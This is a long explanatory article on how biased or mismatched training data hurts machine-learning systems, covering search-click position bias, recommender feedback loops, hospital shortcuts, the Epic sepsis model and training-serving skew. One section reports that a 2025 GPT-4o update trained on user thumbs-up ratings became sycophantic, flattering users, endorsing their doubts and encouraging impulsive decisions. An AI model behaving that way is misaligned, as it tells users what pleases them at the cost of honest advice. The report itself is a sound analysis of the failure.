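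The weighted estimate is noisier than the raw one. For a result with relevance r and examination rate p, the relevance estimate from a single search has variance r/p − r². For result B, the variance is 0.6/0.3 − 0.36 = 1.64, compared with 0.24 if everybody examined B. The engine therefore needs about seven times as many searches to estimate B's relevance equally well, and at an examination rate of 1% it would need about 250 times as many.

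Developers can limit the noise by clipping, which replaces every examination rate below some floor with the floor. With a floor of 0.1, a click at a rank that 1% of people examine counts ten times instead of a hundred. The estimate becomes steadier, but it undervalues low-ranked results again, and a floor of 1 is the same as using raw clicks.

To estimate the examination rates, the engine runs a small randomised experiment. On some searches it swaps the top result with one at another rank, then compares how often people click the same result at the two ranks. If result A gets clicks on 36% of searches at rank one and 12% at rank five, then people examine rank five a third as often as rank one. These ratios are enough, because multiplying all the rates by a constant doesn't change which ordering scores best. The experiment makes some pages worse, but it can be short, and the clicks used for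 training can come from ordinary pages.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel first tested the method on simulated clicks generated from expert ratings of Yahoo search results. As they added more clicks, a model trained on raw clicks hardly improved, while the weighted model approached the performance of one trained on the full ratings. The raw-click model did better when there were few clicks. Overestimating small examination rates did little harm, but underestimating them could do a lot, because it gives a few clicks enormous weights.

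The researchers then tested the weighting method on a live search engine for scientific articles. They ran the swap experiment for seven days and trained on 21 days of clicks, about 7,200. To compare two rankers, they mixed the results of both into one list and counted which ranker's results people clicked more. The weighted model beat the model trained on raw clicks on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranker, it won on 87 queries and lost on 48.

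### What failed to carry over to Baidu

Most of the evidence for such corrections came from simulated clicks, which researchers often generate from the same examination model that the correction assumes. A harder test became possible when the Chinese search company Baidu released 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, along with expert grades for 397,572 query-document pairs. In *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Zou, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained models on the clicks and scored them against the expert grades using DCG, which adds up the grades of the top ten results and gives more weight to higher positions.

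The corrections made almost no difference. The model trained on raw clicks scored 6.17 ± 0.12, and inverse propensity scoring got 6.19. The best of the four corrections, which learns examination rates and relevance together, got 6.24. That correction did help on common queries, scoring 9.15 against 8.81 for raw clicks, but not on rare ones.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found that these results weren't a fair test. Putting the graded documents in random order gives a score of about 6.69, which is better than any of the models. The original team had also taken its examination rates from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data, and a fifth of the documents were placeholders with little or no content. Hager and colleagues cleaned part of the data and trained new language models from scratch:

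| What the training loss compares | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity scoring | Examination and relevance learned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result with its own click | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| All results on a page at once | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

The scores are much higher, but the best model still uses raw clicks. Comparing all the results on a page at once helped far more than any correction for position. In separate experiments with smaller models, the corrections brought small gains at most, and some made the ranking worse.

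Position bias was present. Four ways of estimating it gave similar, steeply falling examination rates, and in the smaller models, every correction that could be tested on click prediction improved it. So the corrections captured how people click, but better click predictions didn't lead to better expert grades. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, beat all of those smaller models. Adding the BM25 score to a model's inputs and then training on clicks gave a worse ranking than BM25 alone.

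Hager and colleagues discuss several explanations without settling on one. One is that experts and users may want different things, since a person in the middle of a task may find a page useful that an expert would grade as poor. Another is that the documents differ. The log contains almost only top-ten results, while the experts graded documents ranked as low as 990 and judged 55% of all the documents they graded to be useless. BM25's success fits this second explanation well, because a word-matching formula is good at rejecting off-topic pages, and a model trained on the top ten has few examples of them.

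The earlier live test measured success by clicks, so the Baidu results don't contradict it. But they mean a team can't assume that correcting for position will improve what its experts care about.

### Position as an input

Google's engineers handle position more simply. Zinkevich advises giving the model each app's position as a feature during training. The model can then learn that the first position itself brings clicks, and it gives an app less credit for clicks it got there. During serving, the model has to score the apps before their order is known, so every app gets the same default position.

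This difference between training and serving is deliberate, and it works only if the model keeps position separate from the other features. Zinkevich recommends adding two scores, one computed from position and the other from the remaining features. The default position then adds the same amount to every app's score, so it can't affect the order. If the model instead learned a special weight for games in first position, the choice of default would move games up or down relative to other apps.

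Companies including Airbnb and Yandex have used a neural version of this idea, called the two-tower model. One network estimates relevance and the other estimates the effect of position. Training adds their outputs to predict clicks, and serving uses only the relevance network. But researchers noticed that a better production ranker produced clicks that trained a worse two-tower model. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) investigated why in *Unidentified and Confounded?* and found two separate problems.

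If results never change rank, clicks can't separate a result's relevance from the effect of its position. For example, if A is always first and B always fifth, A's click rate of 0.36 could be an examination rate (the share of users who look at that rank) of 0.9 times a relevance of 0.4, or 0.6 times 0.6. B's rate of 0.18 has just as many explanations, so no amount of this data can show which result is better. Two-tower models add scores instead of multiplying probabilities, but they have the same ambiguity. If one result appears at both ranks, the ratio of its click rates gives the ratio of the two examination rates. The engine doesn't have to swap results between every pair of ranks, as long as results shown at more than one rank link all the ranks, directly or through other ranks.

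Similar results can also separate the effect of position on clicks from that of relevance. If documents with nearly the same features appear at ranks one and five, the relevance network has to give them nearly the same score, so position must explain the rest of the difference in clicks. Adding features makes this harder because fewer documents are then alike.

The other problem arises when the model can't represent how people choose. Suppose the production ranker uses information the new model lacks, such as an undocumented business rule. Good results then appear at the top for reasons the new model can't represent, and training attributes their extra clicks to position. In simulations based on data from Microsoft's Bing, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke hid 36 of the 136 features from the new model. The less random the production ranking was, the further the estimated position effects were from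 the true ones. When the model could represent the simulated users exactly, and the data were enough to separate position from relevance, the production ranking made no difference. This matches Shimodaira's result for covariate shift.

Weighting each example by one over its chance of appearing at that rank removed the extra distortion from the ranking, but not the error from the missing features. This weighting had no effect when the ranking never varied. The pattern that had worried researchers was partly an artefact of earlier simulations, which sorted the results by expert grades that no model could fully predict from the features. The effect became much smaller when a trained ranker replaced those grades. A developer who plans to use a two-tower model should therefore record everything the production ranker uses and randomise at least some of its rankings.

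### Items that the model scores but nobody sees

Position corrections apply only to results that appear on the page. A video site may score a hundred videos for a visitor and show ten. The log then contains no data on the other ninety, and inverse propensity scoring can't correct for their absence, because the visitor had no chance of examining them. The model trains on the videos it served but has to score all the candidates.

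Because of this gap, the model's overestimates disappear over time, but its underestimates can last indefinitely. Suppose two videos would each get clicks from 10% of viewers, and the model predicts 15% for one and 2% for the other. The site shows the first, collects clicks, and the next model lowers its prediction to 10%. The site never shows the second, so nothing corrects the 2%. Such underestimates cause a continuing loss that no test on the log can detect.

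Zinkevich describes an extreme case in which a new system for an app store predicts clicks for each app from that app's own history with the same query. The system behaves almost exactly like the old one in side-by-side comparisons and A/B tests, so the team launches it. Later the team notices that no new apps are appearing. The system doesn't show a new app because it has no history, and the app can't build a history without being shown. The A/B test did not reveal this because the apps on offer at the time all had histories from the old system.

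When a new algorithm shows very different results, it also changes the data that later models learn from. Zinkevich advises favouring items the model has already seen data about. One way is to allow only positive weights, so that an item with a known good feature always beats an unknown one. Another is to avoid features that describe an app regardless of the query. Otherwise a search for a bird-watching app might return Angry Birds, which many people would download although it isn't what they wanted. These rules protect users from wild guesses about unfamiliar items, but they make it harder for an underestimated item to recover.

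The site can fix this by showing some videos at random. If it gives one of its ten places to a random choice from the other ninety videos, each of the ninety gets about 1,100 views in every 100,000 pages. For a video with a true click rate of 10% in that place, the estimate will typically be off by about one percentage point. However, the random choice will usually be worse than the video it replaces. A site with millions of videos can't test them all this way, and has to rely on the features that new videos share with familiar ones.

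### Letting some spam through

A spam filter has the same problem in a stronger form, because it hides everything it classifies as spam. Users can report spam that reaches them, but they can't correct the filter when it blocks a good message they never see. Delivered mail alone would therefore be a distorted sample for training the next filter.

Zinkevich suggests delivering a random 1% of all traffic whether or not the filter would block it, and training the next model on this held-out traffic, which has the same distribution as the incoming mail. A filter that blocked 75% of spam would then block 99% as much, or 74.25%, which Zinkevich rounds to "at least 74%". Of every 1,000 spam messages sent, users would receive 257.5 instead of 250, an increase of 3%.

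The relative increase in spam that gets through is larger for better filters. If the filter blocks 95% of spam, the same rule raises the amount that gets through from 50 to 59.5 per 1,000, or by 19%. At 99%, the amount nearly doubles, from 10 to 19.9, so Zinkevich considers the method less practical for filters that block 95% or more. A team can still hold out a much smaller share, such as 0.1%, to measure how well the filter works. Ten thousand examples give a quite accurate measurement, and a service that handles ten million messages a day would collect that many daily.

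### Purchases after a click

Online shops often want to predict the conversion rate, the chance that someone who clicks on a product will buy it. The obvious training set contains only clicked products, because nobody buys without clicking first. But in serving, the shop needs a prediction for every product it might display, including many that people rarely click.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018), working at the Chinese company Alibaba, proposed a way round this in *Entire Space Multi-Task Model*, known as ESMM. It uses the identity

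P(click and purchase) = P(click) × P(purchase given click)

The shop can observe clicks, and clicks followed by purchases, for every product it displays, since a product without a click also has no purchase. ESMM therefore trains one network to predict clicks and a second whose output, multiplied by the first's, predicts clicks followed by purchases. The second network's output is the predicted conversion rate, although the model never trains on that rate directly. Training uses every displayed product, rather than only the roughly 4% that people clicked in the team's data.

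On data from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, ESMM raised AUC by about 2.6 points for conversions among clicked products and by about 3.3 points for purchases among all displayed products. The second figure is better evidence that ESMM helps with selection bias, because the first covers only clicked products and can't show whether predictions for the others improved.

ESMM can't fully remove the selection bias, because people who click a product may differ from those who don't in ways the shop doesn't record. Someone who already wants a particular kettle, for example, is more likely both to click on it and to buy it. The conversion rate among people who clicked is then a poor guide to what the others would do if persuaded to click, just as repayments by approved borrowers are a poor guide to how rejected ones would repay. This does no harm if the shop ranks products by the chance of a click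 and a purchase together, which it observes for everything on display, but it matters if the shop uses the conversion rate alone, for example to decide how much to spend on attracting more clicks.

*ChorusCVR* (2025) addresses a related weakness. Earlier methods didn't distinguish well between people who clicked and didn't buy, who gave a real negative answer about the purchase, and people who never clicked, who gave no answer. *ChorusCVR* trains the model to tell the two groups apart. Neither method helps with products that the shop has never displayed, so those still need some random exposure.

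### User ratings and chatbots

Chatbot developers also train on reactions to their own models' answers. ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using these ratings as an additional reward in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, its answers endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

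*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) reports that the new model had done well in offline tests of general helpfulness and skills such as mathematics and coding, and that the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

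A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test measured whether users liked the answers, and the thumbs-up ratings had rewarded much the same thing in training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought the changes together may have caused the problem.

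Like clicks, ratings are a selected sample, because only some users give them. OpenAI could correct for this by weighting the ratings if it knew how likely each kind of user was to rate an answer, but the result would still only measure which answers people approve of. Someone who asks whether to quit their job rates the answer long before they know whether the advice was good. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good.

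## Training on data from one region or one institution

Data from one hospital or one region leave out people elsewhere, who had no chance of entering the training set, just as a click log leaves out results that the search engine never displayed. How much this matters depends on what differs between the places.

The inputs may look different. For example, X-rays from another manufacturer's scanner may be darker, although pneumonia looks the same to a radiologist. This is covariate shift, and a flexible model can often handle it if the training data include some images from each kind of scanner.

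The prevalence of a condition may also differ between hospitals, which is called label shift. If a third of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia, a model trained there will overestimate the risk at a hospital where only 1% do. A model trained on a balanced set overestimates the risk of a rare disease for the same reason.

Finally, the same input may call for a different answer in a different place, which is called concept shift. A person who asks a chatbot for the emergency number needs 999 in Britain and 911 in the US. Similarly, if doctors at one hospital write "pneumonia" where doctors at another write "bronchitis", identical patients get different labels. More data from the first hospital will only teach the model that hospital's labeling habits more precisely.

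### Household objects around the world

In the 2010s, developers relied on image collections that came mostly from rich countries. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (*No Classification without Representation*, 2017) identified the country of origin of about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, a popular training set. Of those, more than 32% were from the US, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures they could place were from the US. In both collections, China supplied about 1% and India about 2%.

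The researchers then asked volunteers in Hyderabad, India, to search the web for pictures of bridegrooms and other subjects from their own communities. Two models, one trained on each collection, were far less likely to recognise these bridegrooms than those in the standard test sets. The ImageNet model often labelled them "chain mail". Web search relies partly on image classifiers, so the test may have left out the pictures that classifiers handle worst.

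DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, avoided this problem by using Dollar Street, a collection of pictures that photographers took in 264 homes in 54 countries, with each household's country and income recorded. The researchers tested five commercial systems, including Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's, and a sixth trained on public data. They counted a system as right if any of its top five labels matched the object.

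For all six image-recognition systems, accuracy was about 10% lower on pictures from homes with incomes below $50 a month than on pictures from homes with incomes above $3,500 a month. Average accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher in the US than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems labelled a picture of soap from a Nepali home as food. DeVries and colleagues think these gaps exist partly because developers usually collect pictures by searching for English words. When they searched the photo site Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, they got visibly different pictures.

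Some of the measured gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street names some objects by their use, so a pot that keeps food cool counts as a refrigerator. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A system that answers "straw mat" has recognised the object but may still be marked wrong. The paper adds the object's ordinary name and function to each picture. More training pictures can't settle which answer is right, because that depends on whether the user wants to know what the object is or what it is for.

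The systems from 2019 are out of date. Newer models train on billions of captioned web images, which closed the gap on ObjectNet and may have narrowed this one. But a larger dataset isn't necessarily more balanced, and if developers collect it using English captions, they repeat the old bias on a larger scale.

Models from 2025 still did much better on some regions than on others in at least one task. *Where on Earth?* (2025) gave vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, 810 pictures from around the world and asked where each was taken. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of 56%, and models scored up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. Some places have fewer readable signs and other clues to their location, so these scores don't measure how well a model would recognise objects such as soap there.

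A country can be poorly covered even if many of its people speak the main language of the training data. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models underpredicted countries with large English-speaking populations. It also lists image sets built to cover more of the world, including Dollar Street and GeoDE. A developer can use such a set to score a model on each region separately, as long as the labels suit every region.

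### Where the patients come from

Medical data are even more concentrated, because hospitals rarely share them. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, reviewed studies from 2015 to 2019 that had trained diagnostic models on US patients, and could tell where at least one group of patients came from in 56 of them. California supplied patients to 22 studies, Massachusetts to 15 and New York to 14, while 34 states supplied none. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, 71% of these 56 studies used patients from at least one of those three states, and about 60% used only patients from those states.

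More recent counts show the same pattern between countries. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* covers 164 studies that reported where their patients lived. China accounted for 28.7% of them and the US for 18.9%, and no patients came from low-income countries. About 75% of public abdominal CT datasets come from the US, Canada and Europe, according to *State of abdominal CT datasets*.

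Such counts show where nobody has tested a model, but not how much worse it would do there. Kaushal and colleagues worry about geographic differences in diet, weather and exposure to chemicals, which probably matter more for some diagnoses than for others. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes a program that looks for bleeding and blocked arteries in brain scans. The test of bleeding detection used scans from 204 cities in 44 states, and the paper reports that the program generalised robustly.

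### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In Google's teaching example about cancer, the hospital's name was a shortcut. Deleting the name from the records doesn't remove the shortcut if the model can infer the hospital from the image.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, then measured each model's AUC on X-rays it had not seen:

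| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test, much higher than on either source alone. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's, so a model raises its pooled score a lot by ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's.

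A rule that ignored the X-rays and used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, so about 92% of the positive cases came from there, while about 80% of the negative ones came from NIH. Because the rule gives only two scores, one for each hospital, its AUC is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86.

The researchers also trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source.

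Most of the drop in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana probably came from losing the hospital clue, which is useless when every patient comes from the same place. The model's AUC in Indiana was higher than within either hospital that supplied its training data, so the drop doesn't show that it had become worse at reading lungs. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

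A second experiment tested the explanation directly. Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set overall. Only the split between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
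| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing which hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, and the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more the rates differed, the better the model scored on the held-out test. A developer who chose a model by that score would pick the one in the top row, which did worst in Indiana.

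A model trained and tested within one hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient from emergency department X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. A model that relied on these differences would pass local tests until the hospital replaced a scanner.

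A shortcut can work on data from every hospital and still fail in use. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube. It would then do well on archived X-rays from any hospital but miss the condition in new patients who haven't been treated yet.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for much of the US health system, released a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes.

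*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those stays (12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

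Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its start to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had stepped in.

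The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so it could score well by detecting that doctors already suspected an infection, much as an X-ray model can by detecting a chest tube. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore reflects a new definition and a stricter test as well as a new hospital, and the study can't separate their effects.

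Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

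The threshold can explain the number of alerts but not the AUC, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but there were about 38 alerts for each of them. Epic had a better argument about tuning, and results from other hospitals suggest that Michigan's figure doesn't hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version, from slightly worse than guessing to as good as Epic had reported.

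In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
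| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites, and the new one did better at every site. Epic's own figure for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right this time. But all four systems had tuned the model first, so the study cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of the new design.

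A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Even the 60% figure is too high, because it leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet. The researchers excluded them because the model gives no reliable score in that hour without a count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases in Michigan and about 54% at Emory.

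Alerts can also affect the labels. Under the study's definition, a patient has sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at every site, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, examined how the definition of sepsis affects a model's measured performance. They trained the second version of the model on about 250,000 past visits to Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, then ran it on 198,494 new visits without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Under the definition used in training, the AUC was between 0.88 and 0.90 for large academic hospitals, community hospitals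 and small rural-type "critical access" hospitals.

The mix of patients mattered more than the type of hospital. About 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who were sent home without being admitted. Few of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. The mix of patients may also explain part of the difference between the four systems in the earlier study. The median visit lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and Emory, compared with about a day in Michigan.

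### Testing at each site

Some models work well outside the places where they were trained. The brain-scan program is one example, and the retinal model in Thailand kept its accuracy in ordinary clinics. In the X-ray study, the models trained on a single hospital's data did no worse in Indiana than at their own hospitals, though there were only 39 cases to judge by.

A hospital can't tell in advance which kind of model it has bought, because a good result elsewhere doesn't show whether local doctors record the disease in the same way or which threshold would suit local patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore recommend that each health system test the sepsis model on its own patients. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham is a safe way to do this, because the scores can't change what doctors do or write down.

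Small hospitals will find this harder. The two critical access hospitals in that trial had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. With about 50 cases, a hospital's estimate of the share its model catches will typically be off by about 7 percentage points by chance. Small hospitals could wait longer or pool their results with similar hospitals, though pooling can hide the differences they are trying to find.

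A single figure for a hospital may also hide differences between its departments. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of clinical measurements had a statistically significant link with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 37.7% did in its intensive care unit. Such counts also depend on how many patients each department treats. Scores with fixed rules performed worse where their measurements were less informative, while the performance of machine-learning models dropped less. This is some evidence that one flexible model can serve several settings, provided its training data cover them all.

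Testing a model on local data also doesn't fix bad local labels. If a hospital labels sepsis cases using its billing codes and tests the model against those labels, the model may score well by predicting how the hospital bills rather than which patients have sepsis.

### What European law asks

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act, *Article 10* requires that data for high-risk systems be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for their purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. These rules cover both training and test data, so a company that sells a diagnostic tool in Portugal can't rely on a test in California without considering whether the patients and records are comparable.

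Article 10 doesn't set a minimum amount of local data or a minimum accuracy for each region. Under *Recital 122*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a provider is presumed to meet the corresponding data requirement if it has trained and tested its system on data that reflect the setting of use. This gives companies a reason to collect local data, although the presumption doesn't establish that the system is accurate.

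An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate provision applies to systems intended for public authorities. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older diagnostic tool that nobody has checked against local patients.

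## Inputs computed differently in training and in use

A model trained and tested on a clinic's own patients can still predict poorly there if the software that computes its inputs for new patients works differently from the software that computed them for the archived records. The model then receives different numbers even though the patients and the right answers are the same. Google's monitoring guidance calls this feature skew.

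### Two programs for one feature

An online shop might predict whether a customer will buy a product, using the number of purchases the customer made in the past 30 days as one feature. To build the training set, a batch job processes millions of past visits overnight. It can combine whole tables and take hours. When a customer opens the shop's page, a second program has to look up that one customer within milliseconds, often in a different database. Some teams write the two programs in different languages. Zinkevich, in his rules for Google's engineers, advises against this because the programs can share hardly any code.

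The simplest mismatch is a feature that exists only in training or only in use. For example, a developer may add a column to the training tables without adding the lookup to the live service, so the model learns to rely on a value it never receives in use.

Missing values cause subtler errors when the batch job and the live program fill them differently. Suppose some customers haven't given their age, and the batch job fills in the average, 40, while the live program fills in 0. If the model adds 0.05 to the log-odds of a purchase for each year of age, the live value lowers the log-odds by 2. A customer whose predicted chance of buying should be 50% gets 12%.

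The programs may also treat the same number differently. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on incidents at Google, gives the example of a serving system that reads a zip code as a cost. Chip Huyen's course notes *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022) add the case of features rescaled with statistics from the wrong subset of the data. If the batch job subtracts the average spending of all customers and the live program subtracts the average of today's customers, the same person gets two different values.

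Sometimes the live value is out of date because services cache values to save time. If a customer bought three things this morning, the cache may still hold yesterday's purchase count, while the batch job works from complete records and includes all three.

The opposite error, in which the training value is too new, is called time travel. For example, a model that predicts whether a visitor will watch a video might use the number of videos the visitor has watched that day as a feature. The live program counts up to the moment of the request, but a batch job that runs at midnight counts the whole day, including the view that the model has to predict. For a visitor who comes once and gets one suggestion, the training value is 1 if they watched it and 0 if they didn't, so the feature matches the label. In use, the count for such a visitor is always 0, so the model predicts that none of them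 will watch. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) call this future leakage and consider it the most harmful form of skew in *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale*.

These mismatches can change P(y | x) as well as P(x). In the shop's training data, a purchase count of 0 means the customer bought nothing, but in use it may also mean the lookup failed. The right prediction for a count of 0 then differs in use, which is concept shift.

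A held-out test doesn't reveal any of this, because the same batch job computed the features for both the training and test examples. Time travel even raises the test score. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues), a checklist based on experience at Google, recommends testing all the code that creates features, because a bug that gets into both the training and test data may be almost impossible to find afterwards.

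### An error that keeps itself going

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how a small bug in the serving code can last indefinitely. In its example, a team retrains its model every day. The system logs each request the model handles, adds the right answer once it arrives, and uses the result as the next day's training data.

An engineer tidying up code in the serving system can accidentally set one feature to −1 for part of the traffic, for instance because a call to another service now fails. Since −1 is a valid integer, the model keeps running without an error, but its predictions are less accurate for the affected requests. The system logs those requests with the −1 in them, and the training code accepts them into the next training set. Until somebody finds the bug, new models learn from records that lack the feature's real value, and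 they also do badly on that part of the traffic.

A made-up example shows why this bug is hard to find. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time with the feature and 80% without it, and the bug affects a tenth of requests. At first the model misreads the −1 and gets only 70% of those requests right, so overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. After retraining, the model has learned that −1 carries no information. Accuracy on the affected requests rises to 80% and overall accuracy to 89%, where it remains, one point below its original level. The system appears to be recovering, and comparing the feature's distribution in training and in use reveals no problem because the two now match.

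A team could have caught this bug on the first day with a schema, a written set of rules about which values make sense. *The ML Test Score*, by Breck and colleagues, recommends one and gives the example that an adult's height is between one and ten feet. A rule that a purchase count can't be negative would have caught the −1, but it would have missed the bug if the engineer's code had returned 0 instead.

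The 2019 paper on data validation also describes a team that measured the effect of skew in the model that recommends apps on the Google Play store's main page. The team found a few features that were always present in the training data but always missing from the serving logs. In an A/B test, removing this difference raised the rate of app installs from the page by 2%. The model had still produced recommendations without those features, so users had nothing obvious to report.

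### Saving what the model received

Zinkevich's rule 29 for Google is to save the feature values that the serving system gives the model and train on those, so that they aren't computed a second time. YouTube's home page switched to this method and got significantly better results with simpler code. If logging every request is impractical, a team can log a small fraction and compare the logged values with what the batch job computes for the same requests, a comparison that surprised some teams at Google.

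Logging ensures that the model trains on the kind of input it will get, but that input can still be wrong. The −1 bug, for example, persisted in a system that trained on its own serving log. Logging also slows work on new features, because a new feature has no logged history. The team can wait for the log to fill, or compute past values from its tables and risk including information that wasn't available at prediction time.

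Under rule 32, the two programs should share as much code as they can. They must fetch data differently because the live program looks up one customer at a time and the batch job joins whole tables. But both can put the data into the same kind of object, and a shared function can turn that object into features. This removes differences in rounding, rescaling and the treatment of empty values, but it doesn't help if the two databases hold different numbers.

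Rule 31 covers tables whose contents change. A post may have 10 comments when the model ranks it and 500 when the batch job reads the table a week later. If the team can't log the feature, it can save a copy of the table every hour and use the last copy made before each request. The training value is then at most an hour older than the request and never includes later comments. That is close enough for a slowly changing table, but not for a post that gains hundreds of comments an hour. According to Google's rules, snapshots don't fully solve the problem.

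Many companies use a feature store, a shared system that holds feature definitions and values and supplies them to both training and serving. This saves teams from writing each feature twice, but they have to run another large system and keep its live and historical copies consistent.

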